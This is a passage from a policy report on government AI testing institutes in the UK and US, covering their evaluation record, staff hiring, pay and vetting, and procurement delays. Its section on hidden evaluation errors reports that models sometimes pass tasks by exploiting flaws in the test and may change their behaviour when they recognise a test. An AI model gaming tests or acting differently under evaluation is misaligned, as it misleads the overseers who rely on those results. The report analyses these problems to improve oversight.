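| Public measurement programmes | 3% (assumed) | 2% (assumed) | 5% |

The same institute has a one-in-four or a one-in-twenty chance of serious failure, depending on the row. The difference between large and small IT projects comes entirely from the assumed cancellation rates. Both rows use the same 11% rate of extreme overruns because Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in that rate between smaller and larger projects. Their data are limited evidence about very large projects, since the biggest budget in the sample was under $600 million. The first total would rise to 29% with the one-in-six rate from the 2011 article, whose projects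 were much bigger on average.

The 5% failure rate for measurement programmes is probably too low. People remember NIST's face recognition tests because they lasted, and a fair list would also include programmes that agencies quietly closed. If 4 in 20 had failed, which is again an assumption, the estimate would be 20%, and it would hardly matter whether we compared a testing institute to a laboratory or an IT project.

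The estimated failure rate depends as much on the definition of failure as on the reference class. None of these totals implies that an institute will *probably* fail. The total for large IT projects comes close, at 49%, only if every project that went over budget by any amount counts as a failure (the assumed 15% that are cancelled, plus 40% of the remaining 85%). An institute that overspends slightly but produces sound evaluations has not failed in any sense that matters to public safety.

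### What the institutes have delivered

The institutes' own work is more direct evidence than any of these classes, though it covers only three years. A good example is AISI's evaluation of Mythos, published six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is the 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos could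 break into a well-defended network.

Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed both simulations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it solved the industrial one in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was already building harder tests with active defences. A model can go from failing a test to passing it within weeks, which strengthens the case for a permanent in-house team.

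AISI has also found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. In 2026 it compared the cyber abilities of models anyone can download with those of models that companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the gap of six to ten months that AISI had measured through most of 2025. A government could use this measurement to estimate how long it has to prepare for a new ability.

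AISI released Inspect, its testing software, in April 2024, and has since added free tools for isolating AI agents during tests and for reading the records of what they did. Other testers can keep using these tools even if AISI closes, whereas most of the NHS programme's unfinished software was not reused.

The American institute has a shorter public record. As the US AI Safety Institute, it tested OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI before release. The technical report, US AISI (2024), covers the design of the tests, the number of attempts and the uncertainty of the results, which lets other experts criticise the work. Under its next name, CAISI, it evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and worked with AISI again on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which they found trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. CAISSI has since stopped publishing its research,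 though in October 2026 its partner Scale AI released a test of models' risks in chemistry, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

This is a good start by the standards of the two IT cases. AISI in particular has repeatedly produced usable work soon after it was needed. But published results are better evidence of the institutes' activity and speed than of their accuracy, because the institutes choose what to publish and outsiders can rarely repeat a test on an unreleased model.

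### Errors that nobody sees

HealthCare.gov broke down publicly on its first day, and that humiliating failure brought the engineers, money and political attention that got it repaired. A poor evaluation doesn't fail so visibly. If testers wrongly conclude that a model cannot help an attacker, their report looks the same as a correct one. The mistake may emerge only when someone carries out an attack, and perhaps not even then, because investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. A false alarm that delays a model's release can be just as hard to detect, because nobody sees what would have happened without the delay.

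A testing method can also become wrong without anyone changing it. Testers limit how much computing power an agent may use, partly to control costs. For a long time this did little harm, because agents soon got stuck and extra computing rarely helped. Newer agents keep making progress, so low limits now understate their ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that the limits also change how fast the whole field seems to advance. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can with code. It made no difference beyond the usual limit on a set of medical questions, so a tester who studied only medicine would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

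Other errors make models look too capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models sometimes complete a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, which earns them credit for an ability they may not have. Ordinary bugs can distort a score in either direction, and AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a success rate alone shows what a model achieved but not how. To find such errors, testers have to review the detailed records of each attempt. CAISSI, under its earlier name, built a tool to search its old records for cheating, and AISI began to audit past evaluations after the July incident. Both deserve credit for looking, but the need for these searches shows that a flawed result can go unnoticed for a long time.

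Publishing the methods helps with some of these errors. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including AISI's testing, and argues that openness has a limit. A court can order a company to disclose a secret sentencing algorithm, and an expert can then check it. But if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, even full access to the model may not reveal what it would do elsewhere. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers this conclusion as a hypothesis.

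Governments can also withhold information about their testing. The Trump administration refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be security reasons for keeping the details of a test private, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the test was careful.

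Joint tests such as those on o1 and Kimi K3 offer a partial remedy, because a second team may notice what the first one missed. They work less well when both teams share an assumption, as many testers did about limits on computing power. An institute could also plant known weaknesses in a model and check whether the testers find them. This would give it something like NIST's answer key, at least for the kinds of weakness someone has thought of.

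The wrong-comparison view is therefore right that IT failure rates are a poor guide to an institute's chances, because the causes of large IT overruns apply to its computing platform and hardly at all to the rest of its work. But the view is too optimistic about the NIST precedent, since NIST's success depends on known answers and visible errors, which frontier testers mostly lack. None of this is a reason to prefer private testers. Extreme overruns are about as common among companies. A developer choosing between two licensed testers would also find it no easier than a minister would to see which had missed something, and might even prefer the one that had.

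## Can governments hire and keep people who test frontier models?

Outsiders can rarely spot an error in an evaluation, so the value of an institute's results depends heavily on the skill of its testers. AI companies want the same people, pay them far more and can often hire them within a week. Governments also have to work within their own rules on pay, recruitment, security vetting, nationality and conflicts of interest. AISI has found ways around several of these rules, while the American institute has had much less success.

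### What testers earn

AISI pays its technical staff up to £145,000 a year, not counting senior leaders. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
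| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The technical allowance is ordinary pay, and it nearly doubles the salary of someone at level 7. But the government's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to base salary, so a level 7 tester gets about £20,000 a year less in contributions than if the whole £145,000 were base salary.

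A salary of £145,000 is generous by civil service standards. The government offered £174,000 for a director general to run its AI and emerging technology policy group, of which AISI was only one part, according to Dunton's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. But £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May 2026, while software engineers at OpenAI start on about $238,000 and can earn up to $1.34 million. Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025) took the OpenAI figures from a salary-tracking website. The Star reports that many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

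AISI can therefore recruit only people who want something besides money. Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, took a first government job at AISI because coordination on AI seemed important and under-resourced (*Why I joined AISI*). The institute can also offer early access to several companies' unreleased models, which no single company can. These attractions may do more to recruit people than to keep them. In mid-2026 AISI advertised a £44,620 job leading its work on pay and retention, which it described as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer.

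### Slow hiring, vetting and nationality

In the AI field, a new employee normally starts within a week of applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil Service World's *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps* noted that ordinary British civil service hiring often takes months. A good candidate can therefore accept another job before a department has finished its interviews. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) found that even the US government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months.

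Some recruits then need security clearance, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. The two lower levels, the counter-terrorist check and the security check, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the stricter "developed vetting" usually requires ten. In its August advert, though, AISI asked for five years' residence for a security check.

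AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads its simulated attacks, is American. Policy and operations staff must meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Vetting can still limit what a foreign expert does after joining. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the clearance process can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in a model might be unable to attend the meeting where officials compare it with secret intelligence.

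Vetting also narrows the field for jobs that support the testers. In spring 2026 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* to run its recruitment and operations. It wanted someone who could attract staff from AI companies and start-ups, but excluded anyone who did not already hold an active security clearance. That must have ruled out most people who had done such hiring in the technology industry.

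In the United States, only citizens can get the kinds of security clearance that an AI emergency would often require, and many of the country's AI experts are not citizens. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a "Secret" clearance typically takes several months, and a "Top Secret" one with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Past drug use can also disqualify or discourage applicants. Delays affect other technical agencies too, including CISA, a federal cybersecurity agency that was trying to rebuild after staff cuts while about 250 prospective hires waited for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

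### Shares in AI companies

AI companies pay many employees partly in shares or options, which create a conflict of interest if the employee later tests the company's models for a government. Selling them removes the conflict, but the employee can lose more in missed gains than from the cut in salary. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. He said in a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star, that with a mortgage to pay it "wasn't a trivial decision at all". Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by mid-2026. A £10,000 holding would have grown to more than £2 million over that period, before allowing for new shares issued by the company.

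The problem is worst for short appointments. The Institute for Law & AI points out that few people will sell their shares for a few months of public service, and that restrictions on what they may do afterwards can outlast the job. Faster hiring would not fix this. A government could let testers keep their shares and bar them from work involving those companies, but there are so few frontier developers that a tester with shares in one would miss a large part of the institute's work.

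### How AISI got permission to hire differently

The main legal obstacle to hiring for AISI was the requirement to recruit by open competition, which protects the civil service from favouritism. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, departments must choose staff "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition" (Civil Service Commission, *Recruitment Principles 2018*, 2018). The Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this rule, but section 12 of the Act also lets it exempt appointments when the needs of the civil service justify this. Departments can then hire outside open competition, through what are called excepted appointments.

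The Commission allows ten kinds of exception, including temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and jobs that need highly specialist skills. Departments can use some of them without its approval. In 2024–25, however, they needed approval to pay someone hired under an exception at or above the minimum for the second pay band of the senior civil service, to keep them for more than two years or to use a second exception for the same person within 12 months. The pay threshold was £97,000 when Owen, then the Commission's interim chief executive, wrote *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. Everyone from level 5 upwards on AISI's current scale would meet that threshold, so AISI would have had to make a separate case for each of its more experienced testers.

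AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024. Its department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that AISI had to be running quickly and that the rest of government lacked the skills the institute needed. AISI and the Commission then devised a pilot of "class approvals", in which the Commission agrees in advance to a set number of appointments of a certain type. The department can then make those appointments without naming the individuals first or seeking permission for each one.

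Under the Commission's conditions, AISI could hire only for specified kinds of role, and had to give candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on the people it appointed. The Commission monitored the results and, as its confidence grew, expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It has since given class approvals to other organisations.

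The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people appointed by exception, whom departments reported between April and October 2025. Fifteen of them joined AISI, including research engineers, a head of testing, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. Everyone else on the list was on secondment, but all 15 AISI recruits had temporary appointments of 24 months, so the exception that let AISI hire them quickly also limited how long they could stay.

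In practice, the end date is flexible. The Civil Service Commission (2025) received 49 requests to extend appointments at this level of pay in 2024–25, mostly for secondees, and refused only two. Another exception lets a department make a temporary recruit permanent after a fair assessment, and the Commission considered 39 such cases that year. AISI could use these routes to keep its best testers if they wanted to stay at civil service pay.

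Under these arrangements AISI has roughly tripled its technical staff since May 2024, to more than 100. It had around 250 staff in total according to the spring 2026 advert, so The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees almost certainly counts only technical staff. The Commission has not published how long AISI now takes to hire someone, but it still looks longer than a week, because the process for the August job had six stages, including a written application, a take-home exercise and a final interview with senior leaders.

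### Do exceptions weaken fair recruitment?

Open competition gives candidates without connections a chance and makes it harder for managers to hire their friends. Each exception removes some of that protection, and the public cannot easily tell a justified exception from a favour. Several appointments by exception became a political issue after the July 2024 election. Stuart (2024), the head of the Commission, told departments that it would review recent cases because of "the importance of public trust in these appointments".

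A DSIT *Response* to a freedom of information request listed an AISI technical recruit alongside a new director general, both appointed without open competition. DSIT's *Response* to another request said that many of its recent exceptions to open competition were for short-term AISI staff with skills the civil service lacked. A shortage of AI testers is a much better reason for an exception than a shortage of senior managers, but DSIT used the same power for both appointments.

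The Commission's review found that departments had made fewer exceptions than usual that summer, and the Commission was largely satisfied with how they approved them. But some appointments lacked a proper justification or were longer than the department could explain. When the Commission asked every organisation a year later what it had done about the review's six recommendations, only about half had fully carried them out, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*.

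Exceptions have not become more common overall, accounting for about 7% of civil service appointments in both 2023–24 and 2024–25. *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025) reported that the Commission considered 442 cases in the first 11 months of 2025, slightly fewer than a year before. This count is weaker evidence, because departments do not submit appointments under a class approval individually.

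AISI's use of exceptions is easier to defend than most. Its candidates face several rounds of technical assessment, and the Commission publishes the names of the best-paid recruits. Wallich argues that some standard safeguards, such as hiding applicants' names, can make it harder to identify people with rare technical skills. Published work is often the best evidence of a researcher's ability, but it reveals their name. Still, the published lists leave out recruits paid below the threshold, roughly those at AISI's levels 3 and 4.

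The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 also adds a small risk, because AISI's freedom depends on the Commission's trust and careless hiring elsewhere in its new department could make that freedom harder to keep. In its 2024–25 audits, the Commission rated DSIT's recruitment "fair" but the Cabinet Office's "needs improvement", the lowest rating it gave that year. Across government, one of the most common serious breaches was failing to get approval for highly paid exceptions.

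### The Incubator for AI

Another unit in the same department had much more trouble hiring. The government created the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence in November 2023, the month AISI opened, to build AI tools for the civil service. The Financial Times reported in September 2025, in a story that Fudzilla summarised, that the Incubator spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. In reply to a freedom of information request, DSIT told the newspaper that the shortfall was "primarily driven by delays in recruitment".

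In February 2024 the deputy prime minister promised that the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence would have 70 staff. It had 46 in June 2025, and about 60 by July 2026, according to its *About us* page. A person familiar with the matter said that nearly 250 people had applied for recent vacancies. DSIT rejected the claim that the unit had trouble hiring, but added that finding the best people "can take time".

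The usual process may have held the Incubator back more than a shortage of willing people did, since AISI was also new, needed similar skills and answered to the same department. But the two units differed in more than class approvals. The Incubator paid an average of £67,300 in 2024–25, close to the bottom of AISI's current technical scale. Building a tool that summarises consultation responses may also appeal less to ambitious researchers than testing for dangerous abilities. AISI had more money and closer links to the prime minister, too.

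### CAISSI's small budget

The American institute has received $10 million in each of the last three financial years. Each year's money would pay 40 people at the federal pay cap of about $250,000, with nothing left for pensions, computing or offices. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the institute, then still called CAISI, could use more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that he wanted it to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in public service, and acknowledged that they could easily earn more in the private sector.

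Representative Jay Obernolte said at the same hearing that the institute would probably need close to $100 million a year, although his own bill to write the institute into law provided $20 million. More money would pay for more testers and computing power, but it would not by itself let the institute offer higher salaries, because the pay cap is a separate rule.

Since then the institute has been losing senior people. In October there were plans to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. In November, ABC News reported departures and the lack of a permanent director, after the administration dismissed one director within days and the next resigned. An institute with 250 staff could absorb such losses more easily than one as small as CAISSI.

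The EU AI Office can appoint outside experts to fill gaps. Its published staff total counts testers together with lawyers and policy officials, so it is a poor measure of how well the Office recruits technical people.

### Borrowing experts in an emergency

If permanent testers are so hard to hire, a government might keep a small team and borrow experts when it needs them. The Institute for Law & AI looked at three ways for American agencies to do this and found a serious limit in each:

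- **Personnel exchanges** under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act let an agency share the cost of a borrowed expert with the home employer, but the law excludes for-profit companies, including all the leading AI developers except any that operate as nonprofits.
- **Expert and consultant appointments** can bring in company staff, but they may not do work that regular employees already do.
- **"Schedule A" appointments** allow a wider range of work, but the agency cannot share the cost with the expert's employer.

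The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on the military reserves. Its members would keep their normal jobs, get security clearance in advance, train together and join the government for short periods during a crisis. The law would protect their jobs while they were away. The other five proposals are a list of the AI experts agencies already employ, contracts that keep outside experts on call, a new hiring power for AI specialists, faster security clearances and better-trained recruiters.

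A reserve would reduce the delays caused by slow vetting, because the checks would be finished before an emergency. It would be less useful for routine evaluations, which are continuous. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that employers may refuse to release their experts in a crisis, when those employers need them most. If a company's model caused the emergency, many of the people who understood that model best would also have a strong interest in the government's conclusions about it.

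### What short stays cost

The number of empty posts depends on how long hiring takes and how long people stay. Suppose an institute needs 100 testers at work and each stays for two years on average. It loses 50 a year, so it must hire 50 a year. If filling a post takes three months, 12 or 13 posts are empty at any time (50 hires a year multiplied by a quarter of a year). If it takes one week, only about one is empty. If testers stayed for four years on average, the institute would need only 25 hires a year, and a three-month process would leave about six posts empty.

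Faster hiring doesn't shorten the time new testers need to become useful. Suppose an institute has 100 testers who each stay two years. If learning the job takes three months, 12 or 13 of them would still be learning it at any time. If they also had to wait six months after joining for clearance, 25 would have no access to classified material. The two-year stay matches the appointments AISI reported in 2025, but the other numbers are invented. An institute that already hires quickly should probably work on vetting and retention next.

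Short stays do have advantages. The field changes so fast that people who have just left a leading company usually have the most current knowledge. They may also know things about training top models that the companies do not tell AISI, although confidentiality agreements presumably limit what these recruits can share. People who would never choose a civil service career may also agree to a two-year post.

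The main harm from staff turnover is the loss of institutional memory. One cause of AISI's July 2026 incident was an old decision to allow open internet access, which the institute did not reconsider soon enough. AISI did not blame turnover for this, but if half the testers leave every year, fewer people will remember why their colleagues made a decision and what would justify changing it.

Short stays also raise a question of loyalty, because a tester who hopes to join an AI company next year may hesitate to embarrass it. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected when the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, planned to keep that post while lobbying for Anthropic (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

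How serious this is for AISI depends partly on where its testers go, and there seem to be no public figures on that. The individual cases are mixed. Wallich moved to the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety nonprofit, and now runs a fellowship that trains researchers for the field, so the public may still benefit from that experience. AISI's careers page describes Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. The institute has also had several heads. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Two new directors were in charge by November 2026.

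Britain checks some of the jobs officials take after leaving government. DSIT's published decisions include one on the government's former chief technology officer, who left at the end of 2025 to become a consultant. The Civil Service Commission took over the most senior cases in October 2025 and considered 20 in the first seven weeks. Most testers are too junior for their cases to reach the Commission, so its records will not show how many testers join the companies whose models they tested.

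AISI's growth is good evidence for the in-house view, because the institute has hired more than a hundred technical people for this work at a fraction of what companies pay. It is weaker evidence that a government can keep them, since the institute is only three years old and many of its staff arrived recently on two-year terms. Supporters of reform can fairly reply that AISI succeeded only after a regulator let it avoid the normal process, and that less favoured teams face delays like the Incubator's. But Parliament did not have to change the law first, and the Commission has already extended the method to other organisations.

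The American record gives more support to the private-testing view, because a federal institute with CAISSI's budget and pay cap will struggle to match the expertise of a well-funded private tester. But private testing would still depend on government hiring. The new office that would license private testers under the FRONTIER Act would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, under the same pay cap and without special hiring powers.

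## Do purchasing rules slow testing?

An institute with good testers still needs models to test, computers to run them on and specialists for jobs its own staff cannot do. Purchasing rules affect only some of this. Early access to a company's model matters most and usually involves no purchase, but a tender for outside experts can take more than four months.

### What an institute has to obtain

| What it needs | How it usually gets it |
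|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Developers grant access under voluntary agreements |
| Models anyone can download | Free, though somebody has to pay for computers to run them |
| Computing power | Bought from cloud companies, or shared on public supercomputers |
| Secure rooms and networks | Shared with other agencies, plus some bought services |
| Specialist contractors | Bought |
| Laboratory and human studies | Bought, or funded by grants |
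| Testing software | Written by staff, taken free from other testers or developed with partners |

In May 2026 the American institute, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before release, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the older arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memoranda of understanding, which record what each side intends to do. CAISI did not have to advertise for these partners or score bids from them. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, so purchasing rules had not kept it from its central work.

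Because closed models run on their developers' servers, the institute needs its own computing power mainly for downloadable models, simulated networks and the software that runs the tests.

AISI mostly buys expertise. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio* describes a contract for chemistry and biology questions, marking schemes and scores from human experts to compare with a model's. The supplier also helps with "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do a task when AI helps them. BidStats' *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* lists a contract for Faculty Science to map the safeguards of selected closed AI systems and the ways an attacker might get past them. DSIT also agreed to spend £150,000 on security tests in which outsiders attack up to 20 of AISI's applications a year.

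Secret knowledge is harder to buy. When it founded AISI, the UK government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the testers need very sensitive information. The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies taking part.

### Where the time goes

Purchasing rules exist because officials spend other people's money. EUbusiness' *EU mulls revision of public procurement directives* lists aims of the European rules, including fair access for all businesses, better value for taxpayers and enough openness to prevent corruption. An AI testing institute needs these protections as much as any other public body. Its staff often come from a small circle of companies and nonprofits, and without competitive bidding they could easily give contracts to former colleagues.

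A tender by the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was called before June 2025, shows what the protections cost in time. The institute wanted outside organisations to help it test whether frontier models could assist with chemical or biological weapons. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* gives the timetable:

1. NIST published the first notice on 2 April 2025 and expected to release the full request about a week later.
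2. In April and May it issued four amendments, which answered suppliers' questions and changed the description of the work.
3. Bids were due on 17 June, 76 days after the first notice.
4. NIST chose five suppliers on 14 August, another 58 days later.

The whole process took 134 days, although NIST was using "simplified" procedures meant for commercial services. Purchasing law was one cause. Another was an executive order on cost efficiency, part of the Department of Government Efficiency initiative, which required extra approvals that NIST did not yet have when it published the notice. NIST warned bidders that it could not make an award without these approvals and might cancel. It did not publish how long the approvals took.

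Even then, the institute had not bought any tests. NIST's award notice of the same title (2025) announced basic ordering agreements, which set the terms for an agency's later orders. They had a $3 million ceiling and could run for five years.

Losing bidders can add further delay. In Britain, a department must normally wait at least eight working days between announcing a winner and signing the contract, so that a loser can challenge the decision in court before then. In the United States, a company can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to suspend the contract in the meantime. Security checks on the supplier can take even longer if its staff need clearance.

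### Purchasing law in late 2026

All three jurisdictions have recently changed their purchasing rules or are changing them. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 came into force in February 2025. The act lets a department design a competition in several stages, which could help the department test an idea before committing to one supplier. It also lets officials talk to suppliers before a competition begins.

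The **United States** is rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, to remove text that neither statute nor sound purchasing requires. Agencies have been using interim versions of the new text since 2025, and *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, describes that phase as complete. Formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage, and Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the first four of 12 planned proposals appeared in June 2026. In its announcement, OMB (2026), the White House budget office, wrote that purchasing should be judged by whether agencies "can deliver capability faster", but it is too early to know whether they do.

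The **European Union** still uses procurement directives from 2014. In September 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the three main ones with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state (Jones Day, *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*). The regulation would also cut the number of award procedures from five to three (The Next Web, *EU proposes a single procurement rulebook with a European preference*). The law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the legislative process to take up to two years (*Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*).

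The proposal would help bidders more than testers. The European Commission estimates in *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic Public Procurement rules* that it would save €650 million a year in administration, but only €80 million of that would go to public buyers. The EU AI Office would gain even less, because the Commission makes its own purchases, including the Office's tender for outside evaluators, under a separate financial regulation. The proposal would affect national institutes in Europe more, and its European preference could narrow their choice of cloud suppliers, since the largest are American.

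### Tenders and model releases

Published records give several other intervals to set beside the American tender:

| Purchase | Interval | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| US chemistry and biology agreements, 2025 | First notice to award | 134 |
| The same agreements | Bid deadline to award | 58 |
| AISI study of risks to infrastructure, 2025–26 | Bid deadline to start of work | 31 |
| AISI cyber evaluation work, 2024 | Listed closing date to start of work | 17 |
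| AISI security support, 2026 | Notice of planned award to award notice | 6 |

AISI ordered the infrastructure study, which cost about £349,000, through a list of suppliers the government had already approved (Contracts Finder, 2026). The last two purchases were faster because DSIT chose the supplier directly. The cyber work, worth about £293,000, began three months after the institute opened (Contracts Finder, 2024). DSIT (2026) said it awarded the security contract this way to avoid interrupting work already under way.

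Five records are too few to show that Britain buys faster than America. They also leave out the time officials spent getting a budget and writing the specification before publishing anything, so the full time from need to contract is longer in every case.

Developers can release several models in the time a full tender takes. If an institute had begun a 134-day tender on 1 April 2026, it would have finished on 13 August. By then, Anthropic had announced Mythos, and AISI had tested it and a newer version. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on 16 June. An institute that started a tender when Mythos appeared would have been at least two models behind before it signed a contract. AISI could report on Mythos within days because it already had the staff, computers and tests.

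### Ways around a full tender

**Framework contracts** are the most common shortcut. A central purchasing body checks suppliers and agrees basic terms once, and departments then hold a shorter competition among the approved suppliers. AISI used one to find a partner for research on models' cyber abilities and capacity to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows that 18 organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Quality counted for 70% of the score, price for 20% and social value for 10%. Rethink Priorities UK won the £5 million contract.

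A shorter list of eligible bidders can weaken competition. According to HigherGov, NIST received only two bids in 2025 for a $2.1 million order to develop cyber tests for frontier models. It had limited the competition to small businesses on an existing contract.

AISI has also bought many evaluations through a single intermediary. In October 2024 it signed a £2.3 million contract with a supplier to run a fund that would pay outsiders to write tests of dangerous abilities (Contracts Finder (2025)). AISI wanted to "massively increase" its number of evaluations, and with one contract it did not have to hold a tender for each. The public entry is dated October 2025, a year after the contract began, so outsiders had little chance to check the spending as it happened.

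**Grants** let researchers propose their own projects, so a funder does not have to specify exactly what it wants. AISI uses them for its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, and for a Challenge Fund that offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Grants are not necessarily quick. Applications to the Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, and Contracts Finder (2025) lists a start date of 1 April 2026, eight months later, though this may be a placeholder because the listed end date is the same day. A funder also has less control over a grant than over a contract, so grants suit basic research better than a test that ministers need next month.

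**Cooperative research agreements** let an American federal laboratory share staff, equipment and results with an outside partner, though it cannot pay the partner. CAISI signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenMined's software can keep the model, the data or the test questions confidential during an evaluation. For example, a company could let testers examine a model without handing it over. CAISI gets useful software this way without a tender, but only when the partner has its own reasons to do the research.

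American agencies with the legal authority can also sign **other transaction agreements**, which are exempt from most purchasing rules and mainly fund research and prototypes. The Defense Department uses them heavily. There seems to be no public example of the American testing institute using one.

**Public supercomputers** supply some of AISI's computing power, so it doesn't have to buy all of it. *AISI on Isambard-AI*, from the blog AI Tech Connect, describes Isambard-AI in Bristol as the institute's main computer for evaluations. The £225 million machine has about 5,400 advanced chips and belongs to the AI Research Resource, a national facility that also includes the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge. Companies and academics have to apply for time on these machines (University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*), but AISI has priority.

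Other officials had to buy the supercomputers, and AISI benefits because they dealt with the tenders before its testers needed the machines. The government committed £300 million to the Research Resource in 2023, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, and has since held a further competition for cloud computing. Suppliers on a framework went through two stages of selection (DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*). The winner has to provide a fixed amount of capacity, plus extra chips on demand (BWL Group's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute*).

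### Buying before the need arises

An institute knows that it will need computers, biologists and secure networks in six months, even if it doesn't yet know which model it will be testing. It can therefore agree on prices and security terms in advance and place orders when a model appears.

In March 2026 CAISI looked for a company to run downloadable models for it. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) asked for new models to be available "within the first few business days" after release. The supplier would have to add capacity quickly without CAISI reserving all of it in advance, delete the data from each test, and keep all equipment and data in the United States. It would also need a checklist to confirm that each model was running correctly, because a badly configured model can look less capable than it is. Hansen's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security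 Reviews* gave the deadline for replies as 10 March, which NIST later moved to 16 March. NIST planned to choose a supplier by the end of June.

CAISI was thus prepared to take more than three months to buy a service that would respond in days. This is sensible if the institute starts early and forecasts its needs roughly correctly. The Commerce Department may make such purchases easier. Its chief information officer, Brian Epley, suggested that the department could follow its department-wide cloud agreement with a similar one for AI (Federal News Network's *Commerce’s cloud BPA signals template for AI, post-quantum buys* (2026)).

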